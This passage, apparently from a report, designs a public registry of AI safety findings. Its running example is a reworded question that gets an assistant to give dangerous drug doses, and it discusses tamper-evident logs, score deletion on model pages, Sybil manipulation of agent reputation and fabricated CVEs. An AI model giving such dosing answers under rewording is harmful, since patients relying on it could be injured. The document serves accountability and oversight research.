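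The record also should not mark the flaw as gone. The assistant still gave three dangerous answers in June, and even zero would have been consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. The March entry is still correct about March, which matters to anyone who relied on the assistant's advice that spring.

### When many systems share a flaw

A registry also has to decide how to record a flaw that several systems share. Suppose a reworded question gets five assistants to give dangerous doses. The registry could create one record linked to all five or a separate record for each.

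A single record covering several systems is easier to write and keeps the explanation in one place. It also shows other developers that the problem isn't limited to one company. But the same trick may have worked in 12 of 60 attempts on one assistant and 40 of 60 on another, and one developer may repair its product in a week while another disputes the result. A single status such as "open" or "fixed" would then be wrong for at least one system. Contributors might also link systems that nobody had tested, assuming they are probably vulnerable too.

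Separate records avoid these problems but create others. A reader who finds one may never learn of the other four. Anyone who counts entries will see five flaws when there may be only one, and popular assistants will look worse because more people test them. Every Eval Ever has a similar difficulty with repeated tests. Each test run gets its own random identifier, and researchers have to work out later which runs are duplicates. This preserves all the evidence and suits researchers who know how to sort through data, but hospital buyers would need somebody to sort it for them.

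The best arrangement is probably a shared record for the trick and a smaller record for each system. The shared record would describe the method and why it seems to work. Each system's record would hold the transcripts, the number of attempts, the date and any reply from the system's developer, and only that record would appear on the system's page. The registry would label each link between the two "tested and affected", "tested and not affected" or "not tested". Negative results also need a date and number of attempts, since a trick that failed five times might succeed on the sixth.

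Findings are harder to tie to derived systems. Developers often build products by modifying someone else's open-weight model, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread this way to future work. The modified files have a different hash, so searching for an exact hash match would miss the connection. The modification may also have removed the flaw or made it worse. A link labeled "built on an affected model, not tested" would warn readers without implying that the product has the flaw. For closed products, outsiders may not know which model a product uses, and two assistants that seem to share a flaw by coincidence may be the same model under different brands.

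### Scores on the model's own page

The closest working example of an attached record is Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in February 2026. Each model hosted on Hugging Face has its own page, where people can read about it and download it. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), any user can propose a test score for any model by opening a pull request, which is a request to change files that someone else owns. The score appears on the model's page, labeled "community", while the request is open, even if the model's owner hasn't approved it.

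The pharmacist doesn't need to know where to search, because the outsider's result is on the page she would visit anyway. A score can link to its evidence, such as a paper or the full logs of the test. It gets a "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing program, but the badge doesn't certify that the test was a good one.

A model's author can also remove or hide a result. Hugging Face's guide *Evaluation Results* says that if someone disputes a score, the author can remove it by closing the pull request. If a benchmark's maintainers hide a model from their leaderboard, its results on that benchmark also disappear from public view on the model's page. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, so a reader may be able to reconstruct what happened, but most visitors will see only a page without the score. A developer could remove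 a safety finding it dislikes from the place where it matters most, and any rules for handling disputes would have to address that.

Hugging Face's earlier Open LLM Leaderboard was stricter. It made results public and unchangeable once someone had submitted a model, to discourage selective reporting, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Its second version covered 4,576 models and had stopped taking submissions by March 2025. But Hugging Face ran the tests itself with one program, which made permanence easier to guarantee than it would be for results that outsiders upload.

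Community Evals is also weak at identifying versions. A score's file can include the exact revision of the benchmark, but the guide lists no field for the model's revision. A reader can try to infer the model's revision from the date. The gap is odd because the site holds the model's files and could record their hash automatically.

### Whether any of the scores concern safety

Neither the launch post nor the guides give a total for community results. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to download each benchmark's scores with their source, verification status and any pull request number, so someone could count them.

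The system has had little room for safety results so far, because a score must belong to a benchmark on Hugging Face's approved list. In March, OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) covered 11 official benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language, but had no safety category. In *New Benchmark Dataset*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, outsiders asked to add their own benchmarks. A staff member told one of them that Hugging Face was limiting the number for now so that the existing ones could grow. The list may be longer now.

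The dosing tester would therefore have to turn the 60 questions into a public dataset, write a file explaining how to run them, and persuade Hugging Face to approve it before proposing "20%" as a score with a link to the transcripts. The assistant would also need a page on Hugging Face. Products available only through a company's own website or API generally have no such page, since there are no files to host. The OpenEvals leaderboard also covers only open models, so attaching findings this way works best for the systems that are already easiest to identify.

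### The link with Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever has some of what Community Evals lacks. It accepts results about open and closed models from developers or outsiders, and anyone can read them. According to Batzner and colleagues, accepted records cannot change, and the project handles errors through explicit corrections and retractions. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, it keeps both. An optional file can hold every prompt and answer, so the dosing tester could probably submit all 60 transcripts, with a note that a lower score is better.

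Every Eval Ever comes close to the registry this idea calls for, but it was designed for researchers comparing test scores, and the pharmacist would have to know it exists. It has no obvious place for a one-off finding that can't be expressed as a number. Each record identifies its model by the developer's name and a label, without a fingerprint, and contributors can leave out most other details.

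A converter now connects the two projects. Every Eval Ever has grown to around 229,000 results, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the collection. The converter takes a record from the collection and prepares a pull request for the model's page on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. Before submitting, it checks whether the page already has a score for that test and flags any conflict. It also sets aside models that have no page. A person reviews the list and gives final approval.

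If the model's owner closed the request, the page would lose only its link, and the full record would remain in Every Eval Ever. It makes sense for a safety registry to divide the work this way, with one organisation keeping the permanent record and another displaying it where buyers look.

The converter currently handles four benchmarks, none of them about safety. They test general knowledge, graduate-level science, difficult academic questions and school mathematics. The wider collection does include safety results. Reuel and colleagues, who draw on Every Eval Ever's data, report that developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents. So outsiders already publish safety scores in a structured form, but this route doesn't yet bring them to the pages where people choose a model.

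Both projects also rely on Hugging Face, where Every Eval Ever keeps its collection. Developers can already hide results on their own models' pages, but a developer that owned Hugging Face could also influence which benchmarks the site approves, what powers other model owners have, and how the records are stored. A safety registry would therefore be wise to keep a full copy somewhere that no model developer owns.

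## What an append-only record guarantees and what it does not

A second copy of the registry helps only if readers can tell when the copies differ and which one somebody has altered. An append-only log makes this possible with hashes, which also identify an open-weight model's files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has saved the hash of the dosing finding can check years later whether the text has changed.

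In a registry with thousands of findings, saving a separate hash for each one would be tedious. A Merkle tree combines these hashes into a single hash that covers the whole collection.

### Four findings in a tree

Suppose the registry holds four findings and the dosing finding is the third. The registry's software hashes each finding. It joins the hashes of findings 1 and 2 and hashes the pair, then does the same for findings 3 and 4. It then joins the two new hashes and hashes them to get a single hash, the root, which the registry signs and publishes along with the number of entries.

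The table shows what happens if somebody later changes the count of dangerous answers from 12 to 2. The hashes are invented and only four characters long.

| What the software hashes | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Finding 2 | 03ab | 03ab |
| Finding 3 (dosing) | e95d | 41f0 |
| Finding 4 | b268 | b268 |
| Hashes of 1 and 2 together | 5d77 | 5d77 |
| Hashes of 3 and 4 together | 90c4 | 1ae2 |
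| Root | f316 | 8b09 |

Deleting the dosing finding would change the root too, because finding 4 would move into third place and have no entry to pair with. Either way, a person who saved "f316" can tell that something in the first four entries has changed, even without a copy of the findings.

### Checking one entry or the whole history

A pharmacist can confirm that the dosing finding is in the tree without the other three findings. The registry sends her the hash of finding 4 (b268) and the hash of the first pair (5d77). Her software hashes the dosing finding, combines the result with b268 to get 90c4, and then combines 5d77 with 90c4 to get f316. If f316 matches the published root, the finding is in the tree.

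The two hashes she received are called an inclusion proof. Each hash takes her software up one level, and each level has half as many branches as the one below, so a proof for a tree of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose three more findings arrive. The original four still form the left half of the new tree, and their combined hash is still f316. The registry sends the hash of the right half, and anyone who saved f316 combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If the registry had altered one of the first four findings, it could not supply a hash that made the result match the new root.

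The proof gets longer when the old entries don't fill exactly half of the new tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for logging website certificates, gives the maximum for n entries as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 hashes for a million entries.

A consistency proof is useful only to someone who has an earlier root hash. If nobody outside the registry kept one, the operator could edit a finding, rebuild the tree and publish a new root hash that passed every check.

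### What a dishonest operator can still do

An operator can still keep two trees even when users save roots. The tester could see one that includes the dosing finding while the hospital sees one that doesn't, and each tree would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can mislead people this way, so they say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The tester and the hospital would discover the difference if they compared roots, but they have no reason to contact each other.

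Witnesses can do the comparing for them. A witness is an outside organisation that fetches each new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one it signed, and adds its own signature. According to *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post from the log software project transparency.dev, a single witness can confirm that a log is append-only, but ruling out a second version requires several.

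Suppose readers accept a root only if four of five agreed witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the operator could get signatures for two conflicting trees only if at least three witnesses broke the rules. In general, with n witnesses and q required signatures, at least 2q − n witnesses would have to cheat. If only three of the five signatures were required, one dishonest witness would be enough. Requiring four makes cheating harder, but the registry can't publish an accepted root if two witnesses are offline.

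Extra signatures add little if they all come from the same organisation. Fifteen custodians hold small devices that run as witnesses, but according to transparency.dev, one team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network. Software can also miscount confirmations. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a program that let users require confirmation from more than one log. The program counted entries instead of logs, so one compromised log could supply all the confirmations.

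An operator could also accept the dosing finding and never add it. The usual remedy is a signed receipt. In Certificate Transparency, the receipt is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, and if the entry doesn't appear, the submitter can show the receipt to anyone as evidence. In a stricter design, the operator adds the entry first and then issues a receipt containing the inclusion proof.

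Neither kind of receipt helps a tester if the operator refuses the submission. The tester would have to file the finding with another log, or publish it along with the refusal and hope people noticed.

The registry's search page might be the easiest place to hide a finding. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out that an ordinary log cannot prove that it has returned every entry matching a search. The dosing finding could remain unaltered in the log, with a valid receipt, and still not appear when the pharmacist searches for the assistant by name. Anyone who downloaded the entire log would find it, and a safety registry would probably be small enough for journalists and other testers to download regularly. A more complex structure, called a verifiable map, can make the search results themselves checkable.

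### Certificate Transparency

Browsers use certificates to check a website's identity. Hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026). In 2011, hackers broke into one authority, DigiNotar. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, trace Certificate Transparency to that attack. Under this system, authorities now send new certificates to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

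Chrome, Safari and Brave enforce Certificate Transparency by requiring certificates to come with receipts from logs. In *CTng*, Kong, James and colleagues (2026) count six log operators, including Google and Cloudflare, and 13 organisations that monitor the logs. Browsers typically require receipts from two logs, partly in case one is dishonest. Researchers have proposed ways for users to compare roots, but nobody has deployed them for certificates. Even the most successful public log therefore relies on some trust in its operators. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, which models authorities, logs and monitors that may all be corrupt, also concludes that transparency can fail.

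The incentives would be different in a registry of safety findings. A certificate authority has to log its certificates because browsers would otherwise reject them. An AI assistant works just as well with no findings filed about it, and its developer would usually prefer that there were none. Certificate Transparency therefore shows that public logs can work at very large scale, but not that anyone would voluntarily use one to record unfavorable findings.

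### Sigstore and signed models

Sigstore applies the same idea to open-source software. A developer signs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties a short-lived signing key to that account. The developer signs the software with that key, and a public log called Rekor records the signature's details. Rekor was receiving about 20 million new entries a week in late 2025, according to Sigstore's *Client statistics*. A safety registry would probably need far less capacity.

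Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using Rekor for open-weight models and have released software for signing them. Anyone who downloaded a model could check that its files were the ones the publisher signed and that everyone else was getting the same version. Publishers could also watch the log for signatures they hadn't made. This would be useful on Hugging Face, where researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens that could have let attackers upload models under other people's names.

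Voluntary signing has not been popular so far. Hugging Face has an older signing feature, but fewer than 2% of its models use it. The Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software, dropped a similar feature because few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

Signed models would make it easier for a registry to identify the system. A tester could cite the hash that the developer had already signed, so the developer could hardly claim that the tester had examined a counterfeit. But a signature shows only where the files came from, so a model that gives dangerous doses can still have a valid one.

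### SCITT and statements by outsiders

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the closest technical match to the proposed registry. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines the roles and message formats. RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two levels of standard. Meiklejohn and colleagues called SCITT an early-stage project in 2025, and its publication as a standard doesn't show that anyone runs a large public service based on it.

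SCITT lets independent auditors and reviewers make statements about a product, as well as the company that produced it. A dosing finding would go through these steps:

1. The tester writes the finding, names the assistant and signs the statement.
2. The log's operator checks the signature and applies its admission rules.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt.
4. The tester attaches the receipt to the statement, so a reader can check it without contacting the log.

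The log must also contain the admission rules, even if they admit everyone. An auditor can then check whether the operator followed those rules for each statement it accepted, but this check doesn't show which statements the operator rejected.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a case much like the exchange a safety registry would need. Several researchers analyse a software product and find a weakness. A third party later states that attackers could exploit it. The producer confirms the problem and issues advice, then releases one update that guards against the weakness and another that fixes it. Readers can follow the sequence and see who made each statement. Issuers can contradict each other, and readers decide whom to believe.

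SCITT doesn't solve the naming problem, however, because whoever makes a statement also chooses the identifier for its subject. Two testers who use different names for the same assistant will create two separate histories. The standard's examples come from ordinary software, and an AI registry would have to supply its own rules for versions, access routes and dates.

Several recent AI projects use related methods, mainly to record what AI systems do. *Right to History* (2026) applies a Merkle tree to the actions of AI agents and cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log like Certificate Transparency's for AI assessments of grant applications. *AIREP* (2026), a format for evidence about individual AI decisions, can refer to an outside log but doesn't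 provide one. These projects could supply evidence for a finding if an operator chose to share its logs, but none gives the dosing tester a place to file a finding.

### Cheaper ways to protect the record

A registry can get much of the protection from simpler tools.

| Method | Cost | Whom the reader has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record numbers that the registry never reuses | Almost none | The operator | A missing number can reveal a deletion, but edits leave no trace |
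| Public Git history | Very low | The host, plus at least one outsider who keeps a copy and compares it | The owner can rewrite the history that new readers see |
| Full copies at several archives | Storage and staff time | At least one archive | Copies can be out of date, and somebody has to compare them |
| Merkle log with witnesses | Some programming, and the work of recruiting witnesses | Enough witnesses to prevent two versions | It can prove that content is missing but can't restore it |
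| Blockchain | A fee for each entry or each published root | The computers that maintain the chain, and the website that displays the records | Nobody can easily remove private or illegal text |

Git, which programmers use to track changes to files, already links its saved versions by hash, so changing an old finding changes the hash of every later version. The owner can still replace the whole history, but anyone with an earlier copy will see a conflict at the next update. For a registry with a few active users, that may be enough to deter the owner from tampering.

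Any registry benefits from permanent record numbers because they give people a stable way to cite findings. They protect against deletion only if the registry issues them in sequence and accounts for gaps. Even then, an operator could delete the latest record and reuse its number for the next one without being detected, unless somebody had noted what the number originally referred to.

Archives protect the findings themselves, which hashes can't do. When Filippo Valsorda, a software engineer, shut down a certificate log in January 2026, he released its contents as a torrent, which many people can host at once. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the log had completed its run without downtime. If the archive is planned in advance, the records can outlast the organisation that collected them.

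A Merkle log can be easy to add. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, added one to a small public directory of encryption keys with fewer than 500 lines of code. Witnesses are harder to get, because they have to be organisations that readers trust and that will still be running in 10 years. Operators also have to be careful, because they can't quietly correct mistakes in the log. IPng, a network operator that runs certificate logs, had to retire one in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into two entries.

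A blockchain makes it much harder to show different histories to different readers, because many computers hold the same ledger. The registry could save on fees by posting only its root once a day. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns against trusting information just because it is on a blockchain. A record that a model gave a certain answer doesn't establish that the answer is reliable or that nobody manipulated the model. ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for AI agents, allows feedback to be marked as withdrawn without being deleted.

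A new registry could reasonably start with permanent numbers, a public Git history and copies at two or three archives. Witnesses become more valuable once a developer could lose a large contract over a finding, because the developer then has a stronger reason to pressure the operator. Storing the findings themselves on a blockchain would be hard to justify, since private text could end up there permanently.

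### What the log cannot establish

A valid inclusion proof shows that the dosing finding is in the tree that produced a given root. If independent witnesses signed that root in March, readers know that the finding existed by then, but the tester may have asked the questions months before submitting it. A tester can also log a hash of the finding before it is public, to show later that it already existed.

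The proof does not show whether the 12 answers were dangerous. The tester could have invented the transcripts, and the log would preserve them in the same way. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who produced it. In practice, it proves only that someone used a particular signing key, which could have been stolen.

An append-only log can prove that nobody removed an entry, but it can't show that testers submitted all their results. One tester might have asked an assistant 300 questions and submitted only the 60 worst answers. Another might have found no dangerous answers and not bothered to file a report. Readers therefore can't treat the findings as a fair sample of how the assistant behaves.

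Being in the log also doesn't make a finding important. The log hashes a misspelled drug name and a fatal dose in the same way, so somebody has to judge which one a hospital should worry about.

### Private and illegal content

An append-only record is a problem if it contains material that should not be kept. A tester's transcript might include a real patient's name, or a malicious contributor might submit images of child abuse labeled as evidence that a model can produce them. If the log itself contains such material, removing it breaks the history, and leaving it there could harm people or break the law.

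The registry can avoid this by keeping the evidence in ordinary storage and putting only its hash in the log. SCITT allows people to sign the hash of a statement when the full text is too large or sensitive to send. If the registry later has to erase the patient's transcript, the tree remains valid. Anyone who lawfully holds a copy can still show that it matches the hash, but other readers can't recover the text.

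Hashing alone won't hide short or predictable information. If a file contained only a 10-digit phone number, someone could hash all 10 billion possibilities and look for a match. The registry should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it, keep that string outside the log, and delete it along with the file.

Keeping the evidence outside the log also gives the operator some of its power back. If a developer's lawyers pressed it, the operator could erase the dosing transcripts and claim to be protecting a patient. The registry could limit this by removing only the affected transcript, keeping the other 59, and logging each removal with a date, a reason and the name of whoever ordered it. The pharmacist might not be able to tell whether the removal was justified, but she would know that it had happened and whom to ask.

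The registry will rarely need to delete the system's name, the test date or the counts, so those could go in the log itself. A free-text description is riskier because people can put anything in it. The registry would do better to keep descriptions outside the log, with the transcripts, and let archives copy the ones that pass a privacy check.

### Deletion, neglect and junk

The case for cryptographic protection rests on the plausible assumption that an operator might delete an embarrassing finding. Hugging Face already lets model authors remove disputed scores from their own pages, and an honest operator may sell the registry to someone less scrupulous. transparency.dev makes this point about directories of encryption keys, whose users have to trust both the current operator and whoever controls the directory later. A log also helps an honest operator resist pressure from a company's lawyers,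 who have less reason to request a removal if it would leave a visible gap.

There is still little evidence that deletion is the main danger. Hugging Face's removal feature shows that an operator can permit deletion, but not how often people use it to suppress safety results. IPng's log failed because of a bug. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, since outsiders would struggle to detect a silent deletion without a log or a copy, but it doesn't show that deletions are common.

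Even with an honest operator, the registry would fail if nobody checked its entries. *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to a shop's security camera that nobody watches, which may help to reconstruct a theft but won't stop it. Checking a safety finding is also harder than checking a certificate log, where website owners know which certificates they requested. Someone with medical knowledge has to read the transcripts behind the dosing finding and perhaps repeat the test, because the hash doesn't show whether the finding is correct.

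Low-quality entries are a more concrete danger because they have already damaged a public directory that was hard to clean up. People who encrypted their email with OpenPGP used to look up each other's keys on a network of servers that exchanged entries. IETF's *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores* (2023) notes that such servers typically act as append-only logs. Anyone could attach signatures to another person's key, and attackers attached so many that some keys became unusable. *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network* (Wolf and Ortega-Arjona, 2024) proposes a way to prevent this.

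A new safety registry will probably suffer more from neglect and junk entries than from deletion, at least until companies have something to lose from its findings. It should still protect against deletion from the start, because the simpler methods take little money or effort and nobody can later save roots or copies from the early years. Most of the money and staff time should go to checking entries.

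Certificate Transparency is least useful as a model for checking entries. Its logs keep out junk by accepting only certificates that trace back to a recognised authority, but a registry open to any outsider can't use that filter.

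## Who may add a record, and what evidence it must carry

A safety registry therefore needs some other filter, and the choice depends on who may add records. An Ethereum standard for AI agents lets almost anyone add a record and leaves readers to sort through them. CVE has approved organisations issue its entries, and some incident collections have editors who pick the cases. The Ethereum registries and CVE both had trouble with junk records in 2026, for different reasons. Editors can keep out most junk, but only by accepting far fewer records.

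### Letting anyone write

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and reached two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Its purpose is to let AI agents from different organisations find and hire each other without a middleman. The design has three parts:

- An identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file with its description and address.
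- A reputation registry collects feedback from clients. Each record is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file of evidence.
- A validation registry is for verdicts from independent checkers, who might rerun an agent's work to see whether they get the same result.

A system like this has advantages for an outsider with unwelcome findings. Posting usually costs a few cents at most, and no editor can reject the record. Withdrawn feedback stays visible, and anyone can attach a response. The dosing tester could publish a record within minutes, even if the developer objected.

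The contracts in use bar only an agent's owner or operator from rating it. A copy of the standard's text from Ethereum has a stricter rule, which requires the agent's side to sign a permission before a client can leave feedback. A safety registry couldn't adopt that rule, because it would let developers choose who can report findings about their systems.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (posted June 2026, revised October), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records.

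| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of current scores that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
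| Rated agents with no feedback left once those scores are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders, and 53% of those on Ethereum have no link to a description file. Even the 3%, 4% and 15% may be too high, because they are based on what the files declare, and an address in a file may not work. Xiong and colleagues' summary nonetheless calls these agents' service addresses live. OB-David's separate study of Ethereum up to 9 June, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents had no client feedback. This doesn't prove that the agents are idle, because they can do a lot of work that never appears on a blockchain.

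Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry running on any of the three main networks. Validation is the part of ERC-8004 closest to independent checking of a safety finding, so all experience with ERC-8004 so far comes from feedback that is easy to submit and that nobody checks.

### Many reviewers, few people

Sybil reviewers are accounts that one party controls and passes off as independent. A new account must receive a little of the blockchain's currency before it can post, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. They also joined groups across blockchains when one address had funded reviewers on more than one blockchain.

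Accounts with the same first funder may be under common control, but the shared funder doesn't prove it. The method can wrongly group strangers who bought their currency from the same exchange, and it can miss an attacker who funds each account from a different place. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates. The evidence is stronger for the largest groups, whose members went through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer left 1,181 records about a single agent.

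It costs so little to make or ruin a reputation because the standard's own summary function takes a plain average, and the scores going into it have almost no upper or lower limit. If an agent has n ratings that average m, one more rating will move the average to any target t if its value is

x = (n + 1)t − nm

The agent with the most ratings in the data had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero.

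Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 stops this trick but leaves a slower one. An attacker can then add k ratings of 100, where

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 would need 10 ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed just one.

There was little to gain from any of this. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in traceable payments. A hospital contract is worth far more, so a safety registry that displayed an average score would be a more tempting target.

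ERC-8004 feedback rates commercial services on measures such as response time and revenue, so it is only an analogy for safety findings. The people who write it have different motives from someone reporting a dangerous dose. But a safety registry that counted or averaged reports would have the same weakness. A competitor could open 40 accounts and file 40 dosing complaints, and the developer's friends could open 40 more and report that every answer was safe. Two or three reports with good evidence should outweigh all 80.

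### Repairs for open writing

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to ERC-8004, which they have not built or tested:

- a standard check of whether an agent is live, with inactive agents hidden from search
- a fixed unit and range for each label, so that nobody averages a score out of five with a score out of 100
- a median or trimmed average, with a cap on each reviewer's influence
- a link from each rating to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without such evidence
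- a cost that rises with influence, such as a deposit that the reviewer forfeits after losing a dispute
- a default filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity, and bars an owner's whole group from rating the owner's agent

Requiring evidence of an interaction would suit a safety registry best. For the dosing finding, that evidence would be the 60 transcripts. Grouping reviewers would also help, but the registry would have to ask testers who employs and pays them, because it has no payments to trace.

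Requiring testers to put down a forfeitable deposit would probably do more harm than good. The dosing tester is a volunteer who may be wrong about two or three of the 12 answers, and a developer with a legal department could dispute every one. Honest testers would risk their own money in disputes that the developer could afford to lose.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage fake accounts can do without trying to identify them. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others it knows, and payments can travel only along chains of these links. Suppose honest participants have extended 10 units of trust to each of two accounts that an attacker controls. The attacker can create 10,000 more accounts and have them vouch for each other without limit, but the honest participants still risk no more than 20 units in total.

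A registry could borrow the idea by letting a hospital give weight to records from testers whom its own contacts trust, but an unknown tester starts with no links to anyone. AgentValve lets newcomers join by paying a fee to an established participant, which makes sense in a marketplace but not for a volunteer with 60 transcripts.

### Approved writers

The CVE programme authorises organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, to assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. There were 502 at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are software makers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. MITRE, which runs the programme, also acts as an authority of last resort, and anyone can ask it for an identifier.

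CVE's 2024 rules give a software maker's own authority the first chance to assign a number to a reported vulnerability. No single office could easily have handled the 48,171 vulnerabilities that CVE recorded in 2025, and a maker knows its own code, so it can often tell quickly whether a report is right. Because the maker also has an obvious reason to reject reports, the rules let another authority step in if the maker's authority declines.

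A safety registry would need a similar way around a refusal. In April 2026 an official at CISA, the agency that funds CVE, called for AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to play a larger part in the programme. If Anthropic became the only body that could number findings about Claude, outsiders would again depend on the company to get their findings recorded. CVE probably wouldn't take the dosing finding anyway, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) limit it to cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

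### Fifty-four invented flaws

In late July 2026, 55 advisories about software vulnerabilities appeared in a new repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many concerned SQLite, a small database engine installed billions of times in phones, browsers and televisions. MITRE issued CVE numbers for the flaws, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) soon listed some of them with severity scores as high as 9.8 out of 10. The software company Red Hat initially gave one flaw a 10.

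The security company JFrog looked into the claims. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, JFrog's own report, describes how he and his colleagues tested six of the SQLite entries:

1. They downloaded the source code of each SQLite version that the advisories named and compared it with the description of the flaw.
2. They compiled the official releases in isolated environments.
3. They ran the commands that supposedly triggered each flaw, with a tool that detects memory errors.
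4. They checked the version numbers and other details in the public databases for contradictions.

None of the commands caused a crash. One advisory attributed the bug to a function that did not exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was 2,706 lines long. A third listed version 3.51.3 as the fix, but the relevant file was identical in the previous version. In a wider audit of the 55 advisories, JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated and that one described a real bug with unverified details.

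Berger suspects that a language model wrote the advisories, partly because an AI-text detector flagged all of them. Such detectors make mistakes. The missing functions and lines are much better evidence against the advisories, because they show that the flaws were not real, regardless of whether a model wrote the text.

MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July, a day after JFrog's report, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Security.NL's *'Kritiek beveiligingslek' in SQLite blijkt door AI gehallucineerd te zijn* reports that the Dutch national cyber security centre had by then issued a warning about one of the entries, and had to withdraw it.

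Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, was angry about how hard it was to get fake CVEs removed (*Fake CVEs against SQLite*, 2026). He wrote that MITRE never contacted his team, and that it seemed to accept a CVE from anybody without validation but demanded a lot before removing one.

MITRE's policy is to assess, "to the extent practical", whether there is reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists. Anyone who requests a number for a flaw must express a good-faith belief that the flaw is real. Berger adds that MITRE's public form has no real identity check and that no later step requires anyone to reproduce the bug. Coopersmith, who works on security at Oracle, thinks this is hard to avoid because authorities that number flaws in other people's software often lack the money to verify reports, or access to the software they would need.

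Approving organisations to add records to a safety registry is useful only if those organisations do some checking of their own. CVE approves the organisations that issue its numbers, but they may know nothing about the people who send in reports. A safety registry could repeat this mistake by approving 20 universities that then forward whatever strangers send them.

Staff at NIST, the standards agency that runs the NVD, used to try to analyse every CVE entry as a second check. But filings rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to MeriTalk (2026), and NIST could not keep up even though it processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. In April 2026 it began concentrating on the most urgent ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one.

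The SQLite entries were also unusually easy to disprove, because anyone can download the code and count the lines. Nobody outside the company can inspect a hosted assistant that way. If someone invented 12 dangerous answers, the developer could search its logs for them, but the public would have to trust its report of what it found. Safe answers to another tester wouldn't disprove the finding, because that tester might have been lucky or might have reached a newer version. A fabricated finding about an AI assistant could therefore last much longer than the few days the SQLite entries did.

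### Letting editors choose

Curators can avoid much of this by collecting cases themselves. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue of AI agents' failures and vulnerabilities that they compiled in September. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a permanent identifier.

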